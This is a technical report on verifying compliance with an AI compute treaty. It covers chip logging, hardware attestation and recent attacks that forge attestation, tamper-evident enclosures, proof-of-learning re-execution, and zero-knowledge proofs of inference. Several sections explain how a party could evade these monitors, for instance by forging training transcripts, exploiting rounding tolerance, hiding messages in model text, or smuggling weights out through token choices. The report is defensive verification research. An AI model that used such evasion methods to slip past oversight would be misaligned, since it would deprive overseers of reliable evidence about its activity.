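Certificate logs can close because certificates expire. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, would stop adding to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down three months later. Even so, *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) proposed moving historical logs to the Internet Archive, since Google could not maintain copies of them forever. Evidence of a forbidden training run does not expire on a fixed date as a certificate does, because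 the model may stay in use for years.

Crosby and Wallach offer a compromise they call *safe deletion*. The parties could agree, for instance, that the prover may delete jobs below 10²⁰ FLOP after two years. The summaries in the tree would then let the prover show that it had deleted no larger jobs.

Old hashes may also become unsafe. Haber and Stornetta note that breaking a hash function would call into question all the timestamps that relied on it, and they propose renewing the timestamps with a stronger function before that happens. For a chip log, the prover should also rehash the stored data, or it might later use the broken function to find a substitute for an old record. Laurie and colleagues do not allow a log to change its hash function midway, so the operator has to freeze the log and start another. A broken signature scheme would do less harm, because the verifier already holds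 the old roots and the links between them do not depend on signatures.

### Unaltered records and true records

These methods protect a record only after the device has made it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user "could insert garbage", which their log would preserve. If the device records a training run as inference, the false entry still gets a valid hash, signature, sequence number and inclusion proof. If the chips bypass the device, their activity creates no entry and leaves no gap in the counter.

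Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. An attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so that the false entries written in between appear sound. They had in mind a machine that starts out secure. Under a treaty, the prover has the machine in its own building from the first day, and might control it before the first log entry is written.

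Haber and Stornetta describe early hashing as most useful when nobody yet knows which records will be incriminating. A company that timestamps all its documents every day cannot later doctor the ones that turn out to incriminate it. Similarly, a chip log stops a prover from changing its account after it learns which jobs the verifier wants to examine. But a state that plans a forbidden run knows in advance which entries would incriminate it, and can falsify them as it records them. The hashes then commit it to the false account, which the verifier can expose only by comparing it with other evidence.

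## Making sure the logging hardware can be trusted

To guard against false entries in a chip's log, the verifier needs evidence that the chip is genuine and runs the approved logging firmware. Chipmakers already sell a technology for this called *attestation*, in which hardware signs a statement of which firmware or software it is running. Cloud customers use it to check a rented server before sending it private data.

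### How a chip proves what it is running

Attestation depends on a chain of four links:

1. **A key burned into the chip.** At the factory, the chipmaker permanently stores a secret number in each chip, and the chip derives its signing keys from it. The chipmaker also issues certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signatures. This secret is the chip's *root of trust*, because every later check relies on it.
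2. **Signed firmware.** At startup, the chip checks the chipmaker's signature on the firmware and refuses to run anything without a valid one.
3. **Rollback protection.** An old version of the firmware still has a valid signature after someone finds a flaw in it. The chip therefore stores a minimum version number in permanent memory and rejects anything older.
4. **Attestation.** The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip hashes its firmware, signs the hash together with the random number, and sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. The random number rules out a report recorded earlier.

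| Link that fails | What the prover could then do |
|---|---|
| Key burned into the chip | Sign false log entries and reports on any computer, in the chip's name |
| Signed firmware | Install firmware that leaves forbidden jobs out of the log |
| Rollback protection | Reinstall an old version with a known flaw and use the flaw to take over the logging |
| Attestation | Run unapproved firmware without the verifier noticing |

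A leaked key does the most damage because it can defeat the other protections too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such a leak in AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys, so the attack would leave no physical damage to alert an inspector. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key so a verifier can tell from the signature how recent the firmware is. Anyone with the secret can calculate the newest version's key and use it to sign reports from a processor running old, flawed firmware.

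The approved software may also have flaws. An attestation report covers the software loaded at startup, so it does not reveal a later break-in. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at companies that use attestation to assure customers that their prompts stay private. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the attested software. Outside reviewers had checked that software for months and noticed one of the weaknesses involved, but they missed the steps the attacker used. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Logging firmware could be much smaller than software that serves AI models, and so easier to review, but it would have to withstand attacks by a state.

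Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a particular internet connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none stopped an attacker from letting a customer check a genuine server and then diverting the customer's data to another machine. Under a treaty, a report could come from a compliant chip in another building while the chip in the rack does something else.

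### What present chips can attest

Ansari considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant current chip because the protections are on the AI chip itself. The H100's startup checks and signed reports rely on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. These features are part of *confidential computing*, which isolates data while a computer processes it so that a cloud company cannot read its customers' data on its own servers. Like a cloud customer, the verifier has to rely on a machine that someone else owns.

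Ansari wrote in April 2026 that, according to the sources he reviewed, confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a newer mode on Nvidia's B300 that covers groups of up to eight chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this generation of chips also encrypts the fast links within a server. But *The Serialized Bridge* notes that customers cannot yet get attestation for the software that manages those links, and that the protection does not yet extend to the networks between servers. A training run on 10,000 chips would use 1,250 groups of eight, and no attestation would cover the connections between them.

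An AI chip's attestation also depends on the ordinary processor in the same server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the protected software on this processor has full control over the AI chip's configuration. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine Nvidia's protections.

### Attacks on attestation keys in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, university researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access and a device that, according to SecurityWeek, costs less than $1,000 to build. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and an attacker with such a key can forge attestation reports. Because Nvidia's attestation relies on the server's processor, the researchers could also pass Nvidia's check while running work on AI chips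 outside the protected environment.

A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack device costs under $200. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief access to the machine, and a prover has both from the start. On Intel processors, the researchers changed the stored record of which software had started, so that an attacker's software could pass as trusted. They also copied a victim's memory and then restored the original data, leaving the victim with no sign of tampering.

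Neither Intel nor AMD treats such physical attacks as flaws it has to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that they are outside the scope of its protection. AMD ruled out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), but AMD (2026) released fixes in May for flaws that an attacker could exploit through software. In a notice about two earlier physical attacks, Intel (2025) advised anyone relying on a server to find out how well its owner protects it.

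That advice makes sense for cloud customers, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its own machines, but under a treaty the owner is the suspect. A robust fix would require new encryption hardware in the processor, and Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for one. Instead, *TEE Anchor* proposes that each organisation issue certificates for the processors it manages, so that a customer can reject a report from a machine outside its guarded buildings. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Sakurai assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's machines, so a rival state could not rely on a certificate from the prover. An international body could issue the certificates instead, after inspecting each server. A key stolen from an unregistered machine would then be useless, but the prover could still attack a registered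 one.

The price of the equipment would not deter a state. Building a $200 device for each of the 1,250 servers in a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost the prover $250,000, less than 0.1% of the price of the chips. Opening 1,250 servers undetected by guards or cameras would be harder.

The attacks also weaken Shavit's argument that most physical attacks would damage the chip and leave evidence for inspectors. The attack devices sit between the processor and its memory and can leave both intact. An AI chip's own memory is in the same package as its processor and is much harder to reach, so a log whose keys never left the AI chip would probably resist these attacks, though not attacks that exploit a flaw in the chip's own firmware.

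### Distrust of the chipmaker

A prover may benefit from sabotage at the factory even if it never touches the hardware. Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-funded groups and states. He thinks a state could alter chips' circuits one by one in a laboratory, but doubts that even it could afford to do this to thousands of chips. He considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging more serious, because it would affect a whole production run.

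Each side has reasons to suspect the other's suppliers. If the United States submits logs from Nvidia chips, China may fear that Washington can obtain Nvidia's keys. Sakurai notes that chipmakers know a chip's signing key or the secret behind it, so a company working with its government could forge reports that pass every check. If China submits logs from Huawei chips, Washington would have the same worry. A prover that uses foreign chips fears instead that hidden functions could leak its secrets or switch the chips off.

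Open designs address part of this problem. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the small part of a chip that holds its root of trust. Engineers from both countries can search these designs for flaws, whereas most commercial designs are secret. But inspecting a design doesn't reveal whether the factory followed it, and a manufacturer could still make a hidden change to the silicon, such as altering the dopants.

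### The search for trusted electronics in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors face a smaller version of this problem. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they want to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the weapon works. Researchers have therefore tried to build an *information barrier*, a device that analyses the measurement in secret and shows only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust the device's electronics, but the country that owns the warhead fears that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspectors fear that the country has rigged it to show green for a fake.

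This work has succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers at Princeton University built a prototype around a 1975 processor design that has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Nuclear treaties have nevertheless worked well without such devices. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nonproliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. Inspectors of American and Russian weapons mostly made simple measurements on site, supplemented by satellites and other sources. Verifiers gained confidence from access and from several independent kinds of evidence.

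Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Simple measurements will not be enough, because a chip that has been tampered with can look exactly like one that hasn't. He also notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Chip logging could similarly start in a few civilian data centres, where a flaw in the hardware would do less harm.

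### Tamper-evident packaging and later inspection

The least ambitious way to protect the logging hardware is for the verifier to leave it with the prover and check later for signs of tampering. The verifier could seal each chip in packaging that visibly breaks when opened and record a hard-to-copy feature of the seal, such as a random pattern of particles. At the next visit, the verifier would check that the seal is intact and matches the record.

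A tamper-evident seal could reveal attacks that require opening the chip. To reveal the attacks of 2025 and 2026, the seal would have to enclose the whole server, including its ordinary processor and memory. Technicians would break it whenever they replaced a faulty part, so an inspector would have to watch each repair and fit a new seal. A seal would not reveal that the prover had extracted a key through software, or that the hardware had left the factory with a backdoor.

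The seals may not withstand a state either. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Their paper drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Cankaya would use seals only as one of several layers of protection, and adds that the verifier does not fully know what its rival can do.

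### FlexHEG: a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A more ambitious design would make the hardware react to an intruder. FlexHEG (*flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*), a design by James Petrie and colleagues, puts an AI chip and a security-focused chip called a *guarantee processor* in one sealed enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which encrypts and authenticates the data.

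According to Ansari, the guarantee processor could count a training run's FLOP without double-counting, hash the training data, and account for enough of the chip's work to show that certain operations did not happen. If sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The intruder would then have no key to forge the log with, and the verifier would notice that the chip had stopped reporting.

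Concentrating the defences in one enclosure also creates a single point of failure, because anyone who gets past the guarantee processor controls everything the chip records. Nobody has published measurements of how much routing all the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down. A false alarm that killed a chip could be expensive, since the price in MIRI's draft treaty comes to about $31,000 per H100. The parties would also have to decide whether a dead chip indicated tampering or a faulty sensor.

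The enclosure does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can examine its design, but the two sides would still have to agree on a factory to make it. If the guarantee processor could also enforce rules, as in some proposed versions, a state might fear that a rival would use it to switch off the state's data centres.

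Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Some components may come sooner. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These are not data-centre AI chips, but a guarantee processor would not need to be a data-centre chip. Older chips would remain a problem, as Gomes (2026) acknowledges in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which proposes relying on FlexHEG to govern downloadable AI models.

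### Cross-checking devices from both sides

Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to building complex processors that two rival states can both trust. In his plan, each side trusts only devices it made itself and uses them to check the other side's. He would treat every foreign processor as untrusted, even after an inspection.

In the network taps described earlier, the verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes, and the prover checks the output on its own equipment. Both sides must trust the optical parts between them, so either could remove one without warning and examine it in a laboratory.

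The verifier's device sits in the prover's building, so people or sensors have to guard it. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the verifier's equipment, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the optical parts. Under these conditions, a prover would gain nothing by breaking the device, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To cheat, the prover would have to make the device produce false hashes that also pass later checks.

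This plan avoids the chipmaker's keys and the weaknesses of current attestation, but it has drawbacks. Each state must be able to trust its own devices, and Cankaya says that securing the supply chain for even one side's processors takes national security agencies years and expensive infrastructure. Most countries do not make advanced chips and would have to rely on an ally's. Cross-checking also suits small devices with a fixed task better than AI chips. It can secure a record of the traffic on a cable, but not a snapshot of the weights inside a chip that only one company makes.

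A dishonest device could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong result, which would cause a fault. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if faults exceed it. Devices that check each other may also share a weakness. SAFER PATH, an earlier design for computing safely on possibly sabotaged chips, was meant to use different kinds of processor, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip.

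Cankaya has not yet specified how to protect the equipment during manufacture, construction and installation. A prover that replaced the verifier's device before the guards arrived could defeat the system from the first day.

### Readiness ratings from April 2026

Ansari's taxonomy rates the maturity of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI, using a scale adapted from engineering. He based each rating on the most advanced public work reported in publications from 2022 to 2026, and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. He did not test any of the mechanisms himself.

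| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms that bear on trusted logging |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Attestation that builds on commercial chips; registers of chips |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Attestation that withstands a state; attestation of AI workloads; FLOP meters on the chip; FlexHEG |
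| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to implementation | Chips that start a training run only after several parties approve it cryptographically |

Ansari concluded that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. He thought the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand attack by a state was large but narrowing. Nvidia's support for groups of eight chips fits that view. But the attack of September 2026 showed that a $200 device could defeat the security of current server processors, which makes the gap look wider than it did in April.

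The taxonomy does not include cross-checked devices as a separate mechanism, so Cankaya's plan has no rating. The high rating for physical inspection may also give too favourable an impression of his plan, because it reflects periodic visits to data centres, for which Ansari's sources found no technological obstacle. In a framework that Ansari also cites, the highest level of assurance adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and is described as not yet feasible. The round-the-clock guarding that Cankaya requires is closer to that level than to a periodic visit.

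## Checking the log against the declared work without exposing secrets

Even a logging device that no one has tampered with gives the verifier only hashes. The verifier cannot tell from a hash whether it came from a customer's question or from part of a forbidden model, so they have to ask the prover what work produced it and then test the answer. The most direct test is *re-execution*, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result. This is difficult because two chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation, and the verifier would need the prover's weights and data to repeat the work.

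### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a form of re-execution for disputes over stolen models, meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model rather than copied it.

At each step of training, the computer takes a batch of data and calculates the *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights:

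new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The *learning rate* η controls the size of the adjustment. During training, the prover saves a *checkpoint* (a full copy of the weights) every k steps. It also records the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch. The verifier can then check any segment of the run:

1. It chooses two neighbouring checkpoints, Wₜ and Wₜ₊ₖ.
2. It asks for the data that the prover used between them and compares the data with the recorded hashes.
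3. It loads Wₜ and repeats the k steps, which gives its own result, W′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. It accepts the segment if d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance δ, which the parties set beforehand, allows for honest differences between machines.

Suppose a model has only one weight, its error on a data point x is ½(weight − x)², and η is 0.1. The gradient is then the weight minus x. Starting from 2, the data points 5, 4 and 6 move the weight to 2.3, 2.47 and 2.823. If the verifier's machine gets 2.8231 and δ is 0.001, the segment passes. If the prover had trained on 9 instead of the declared 6, its checkpoint would be 3.123. The verifier would still get about 2.823 from the declared data, so the segment would fail.

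Re-running every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier re-runs only a random sample. If a run has 100 segments and the prover has forged ten, a sample of five has a 42% chance of including a forged one. A sample of twenty has a 90% chance, but re-running it takes a fifth of the original computation.

Jia and colleagues save effort by re-running only the training segments that change the weights most in each pass through the data. Honest changes tend to be small, and someone who invents a record without doing the training will probably have to make the weights jump somewhere. But a forger who knows this rule can put the false steps in segments the verifier will not re-run. Shavit cites later research in which forged records passed the original check. Forgery would be riskier if the verifier also re-ran some segments chosen at random after the prover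 had committed to its record.

Storing the checkpoints is manageable. A hundred checkpoints of a one-terabyte model fill five 20-terabyte hard drives, or several times as many if the prover must also save the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight. Saving fewer checkpoints takes less space, but each segment then takes longer to re-run.

The verifier also has to check where the run began. If the prover says the run started from random weights, a statistical test can show whether those weights fit the declared random distribution. If the run started from an existing model, the prover has to supply the record for that model too, and so on back to a random start. Under a treaty that caps training FLOP, this chain of records would let the verifier add up the operations behind a model even if the prover split the run into smaller ones.

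### Proof of training transcript

Jia and colleagues defended against an outsider who has the finished model and the training data but does not know the data order or the random choices made during training. They aimed to make forgery take at least as much work as honest training. Under a treaty, the likely forger is the party that trained the model. Shavit calls this version of the problem *proof of training transcript* and considers it strictly harder than defending against an outsider.

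The prover in this case has the complete, genuine record of the run, so it can change only the incriminating parts, such as a forbidden dataset, rather than invent a whole sequence of training steps that leads to the weights the chip recorded. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit gives the example of a state that would pay double to carry out a forbidden run undetected.

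Shavit's definition sets three conditions for a good protocol. The verifier must accept a true transcript with high probability. The check must take no longer than a set time, J. A forger who spends less than a time F must have at most a small chance of passing off a transcript with substantially different data or settings. The designer wants J short and F as long as possible. Shavit left the search for a protocol with proven security to future work, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated this kind of proof as needing research and development.

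Some forgeries are easy to prevent. A prover could falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting weights, or divide a long run into short ones and claim that each began from random weights. The treaty could require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short *seed*, or starting number. The verifier can then recalculate the starting weights and reject any others.

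Because the snapshot contains only one chip's share of the weights, a prover could also try to build a false model around that genuine fragment. Shavit's intuition, which nobody has proved, is that this would be about as hard as forging the whole transcript. The false weights would need a believable training history, and at every step they would have to produce the same inputs to the fragment that caused its real changes.

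The verifier's one advantage is that the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows how the verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up secret collections of tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. But the prover would probably insist on inspecting these tests, as it would any monitoring software, and that would reveal them.

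### Committing to the training data in advance

Knowing the true run helps the prover less if it must commit to the data before the run begins. Shavit proposes that the prover hash its settings and ordered training data at the start, and that the chip's firmware log this hash. The prover does not yet know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it cannot design false data that leads to the weights in the snapshot.

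*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a way to commit to the random seed, so that the prover cannot choose convenient randomness afterwards. It also introduced a test of whether a model trained on the declared data. A model temporarily *overfits* to examples it has just trained on, meaning it does unusually well on them. The verifier can take a checkpoint and compare its error on the batches that supposedly came just before with its error on other data. If the model does no better on the declared batches, it probably never trained on them. In the paper's experiments, these procedures caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

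*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies two limits of this work. The prover has to show the verifier its training data, weights and code. The protocol also does not apply when the data are not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task become training data. The prover could still commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it. The verifier could then re-run the inference that produced a batch and the weight update that followed. These checks would test each piece of the run, but the prover would know the current weights when it committed to each batch, which would give it more room to plan a forgery.

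### Why rounding leaves room for deception

Re-execution is harder because the same calculation can give different answers. Chips store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. During training, each small difference carries over into the next step, so the results of two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge.

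The tolerance δ absorbs these differences, but a cheater can exploit any difference it allows. In the one-weight example, training on 6.005 instead of 6 changes the result by 0.0005, and the segment passes.

The same problem affects inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes three things a prover could hide by blaming mismatches on rounding errors: messages encoded in the model's text, unreported software changes, and extra requests in a *batch*, the group of requests a chip processes together.

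### Repeating inference exactly

Cankaya found that most of this apparent noise is not random. He ran language models from several developers on two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without changing the programs or switching on any special settings. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, as long as five conditions stayed the same:

- the model of chip
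- the versions of the software
- the number format and the routines that handle it
- the way the AI model was split among chips
- the number of requests in the batch

Two cards of the same type, rented from different cloud companies, also gave identical results. The contents of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results.

The exception was a set of routines for models whose weights are stored as whole numbers. In those routines, different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Switching to another routine made the results repeatable, and Cankaya says modern inference software rarely uses the original kind.

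Four of the five conditions rarely change, so the prover only has to add the batch size to its records, one whole number for each forward pass. The verifier can then demand an exact match. An alternative is to rewrite the routines so that the batch size does not affect the result. Cankaya cites earlier work in which this reduced the system's speed by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a minimal loss with its V4 models.

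Cankaya also wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the arithmetic of an AI chip on an ordinary processor. It predicted every bit of the results from Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 chips. Most tests used separate parts of a model with four billion parameters, and one covered a complete forward pass. The emulator could be useful between rival states because the verifier could check the prover's work on processors it already trusts instead of buying the same AI chips.

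He also found that batch size did not affect the results when the chip was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. When it was generating text, neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave the same result. In these cases, an operator could add an unreported request to the batch, and the declared outputs would still match exactly. The verifier would need other evidence, such as chip-hours or power use, to detect the extra work.

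### Checking text against its random seed

When the verifier cannot repeat a computation exactly, it can check whether the differences look like ordinary rounding error. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed such a check in 2025 to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out through its answers. Inference servers may send out about a terabyte of tokens a day, so an attacker who could replace all of that text could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a day.

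A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 20% and "bird" 10%. The server chooses "cat" if the number is below 0.7, "dog" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "bird" if it is higher. A verifier that knows the random seed can repeat the draw. If the number is 0.45, the token should be "cat", and a rounding error will not change that, but at 0.6999 a tiny error could change "cat" to "dog", so the verifier has to accept both. An attacker can therefore choose between tokens freely only when the draw falls close to a boundary. Text that encodes stolen weights would contain many tokens that are very unlikely given the seed.

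Cankaya notes that statistical schemes, including another that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, can limit how much hidden information gets out but cannot stop all of it. As with network taps, such a limit protects a large model much better than it protects a short description of a training method.

### Telling rounding from tampering in training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical check to training. The system is for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing model to their needs and want to be sure the company does the work properly.

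Before the job starts, the customer or a third party runs the declared training on several types of chip and measures how much the gradients differ. The range of these honest differences sets the limit for later checks. Su and colleagues compare gradients because the update rule can shrink the effect of tampering on the weights. They also examine the full distribution of differences, since a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. After the company commits to its record of the run, a random draw selects some intervals, and a committee repeats the training in them.

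The researchers tested the system on language, image-recognition and image-generating models. It detected every attempt to skip data, reuse old gradients, lower the numerical precision or alter the data. They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the company knows the boundary and keeps its tampering inside it. This never changed the model's behaviour in the way the attacker wanted. The same attack succeeded in at least one setting against proof-of-learning and in at least one against the overfitting test of Choi and colleagues.

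Honest work failed the check less than 0.5% of the time when the training settings stayed fixed, and at most 1.1% of the time when the data, settings or verifier's chips changed. If 0.5% of honest intervals failed, an inspection of 100 intervals would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

The system added 14.3% to the training computation. This is more than the 10% that Cankaya expects operators to accept for monitoring, but much less than the computation added by making the training exactly repeatable, which was 4.75 times as much, or about 68%, in the researchers' comparison. Keeping checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996.

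These results may not carry over to a treaty. Su and colleagues assume the company wants to maximise profit and will lose a deposit if the committee catches it, but a state might value a forbidden model far more than any deposit. They also assume the party setting the boundary is honest, and they leave out attacks on the running averages that training methods keep alongside the weights. Their system does not keep data private during a dispute.

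### A sealed facility that both sides control

Re-running even one segment of a training run exposes the model weights, the prover's most valuable secret, because each checkpoint is a complete copy of the model at that stage. Jia and colleagues reduce the exposure of training data by having the prover reveal only the batches the verifier selects, but the verifier still has to load the weights.

Shavit would therefore do the checking on a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The check would go as follows:

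1. The prover gives the verifier hashes of the training transcript.
2. Later, it loads the real settings, data and checkpoints into the cluster.
3. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, then re-runs the selected segments.
4. The cluster runs agreed programs that test whether the training complied with the treaty. A program might measure the finished model's score on a set of dangerous tasks.
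5. The verifier learns only whether each check succeeded.

The cluster can be much smaller than the data centre it checks. To re-run 1% of the work of 100,000 H100s, the parties would need about 1,000 similar chips. At the price in the MIRI draft, these would cost about $31 million, or 1% of the value of the chips under inspection. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% overhead.

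The main difficulty is that both sides have to trust the cluster's hardware, as they do with the information barriers in nuclear inspections. But two states can jointly guard one small building far more easily than every server in a country. They could also pick the chips at random from a larger stock and destroy any memory device before it leaves the building. A rigged test program could still leak one bit of information with each result.

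The cluster also has to reproduce work done on many kinds of chip, and Shavit expects that keeping it compatible with the prover's equipment will be hard. He suggests reducing the need for re-execution by asking the prover follow-up questions. For example, the verifier could ask for extra checkpoints between two that the prover has already declared, with the model's error falling steadily from one to the next. An honest prover could calculate these in its own data centre, but a forger might be unable to produce a convincing set. A neutral cluster would still have to check the answers, but it might not need to be powerful enough for large-scale training.

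### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography makes it possible to check work without a shared building. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red and which is green. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and then shows them to you again. You can always tell whether your friend swapped them if the colours differ. With identical balls you would have to guess, and your chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

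A proof could show that an AI model with a certain commitment produced a certain reply. The main obstacle has been speed. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers, says that producing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, but that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years.

On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it partly as a possible tool for verifying compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. With FlashProve, a model's owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights and then, for each request, produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply.

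The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) report the following costs.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
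| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Storing or sending a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Total GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Proving 24 requests together takes nearly four minutes and reaches 110 tokens a second. Proving one request alone reaches only about 17 tokens a second. The verifier needs no AI chip, so a state could check the proofs on its own simple processors.

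FlashProve is better suited to spot checks than to continuous monitoring. Proving a request takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, which is too much to prove every request. If monitoring may use 1% of a data centre's computing, the prover could prove about one request in 7,000 to 9,500. With the same budget, a sealed facility could re-run one request in 100. The prover can wait to produce a proof until the verifier has selected a request, because hashes already commit the prover to the traffic.

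It also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too short for long documents or for AI agents that work for hours. It serves users who already know the question and the answer, but a treaty verifier should normally see neither, so the proof would have to refer to hashes of the messages in the log. A valid proof also doesn't cover the other work in the data centre. According to Razzaq, Anthropic's proposed uses include confirming that hardware is serving inference, but the verifier would also need a complete account of the chips' time. Otherwise, the prover could prove some replies while other chips trained a secret model.

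The system's security also has gaps. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and the software that produces the protocol's proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake in that software could leak the prover's secrets, though it should not let a false proof pass, because the verifier checks each proof separately.

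Rounding is another difficulty. In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) points out that existing proof systems replace a model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the calculation they prove can differ from the one the company runs. Song proposes proofs for models as companies normally serve them, with a separate rounding limit for each type of operation. In tests with five models, the limits wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. The method also checks a random part of the work instead of every layer, which should reduce the computation needed.

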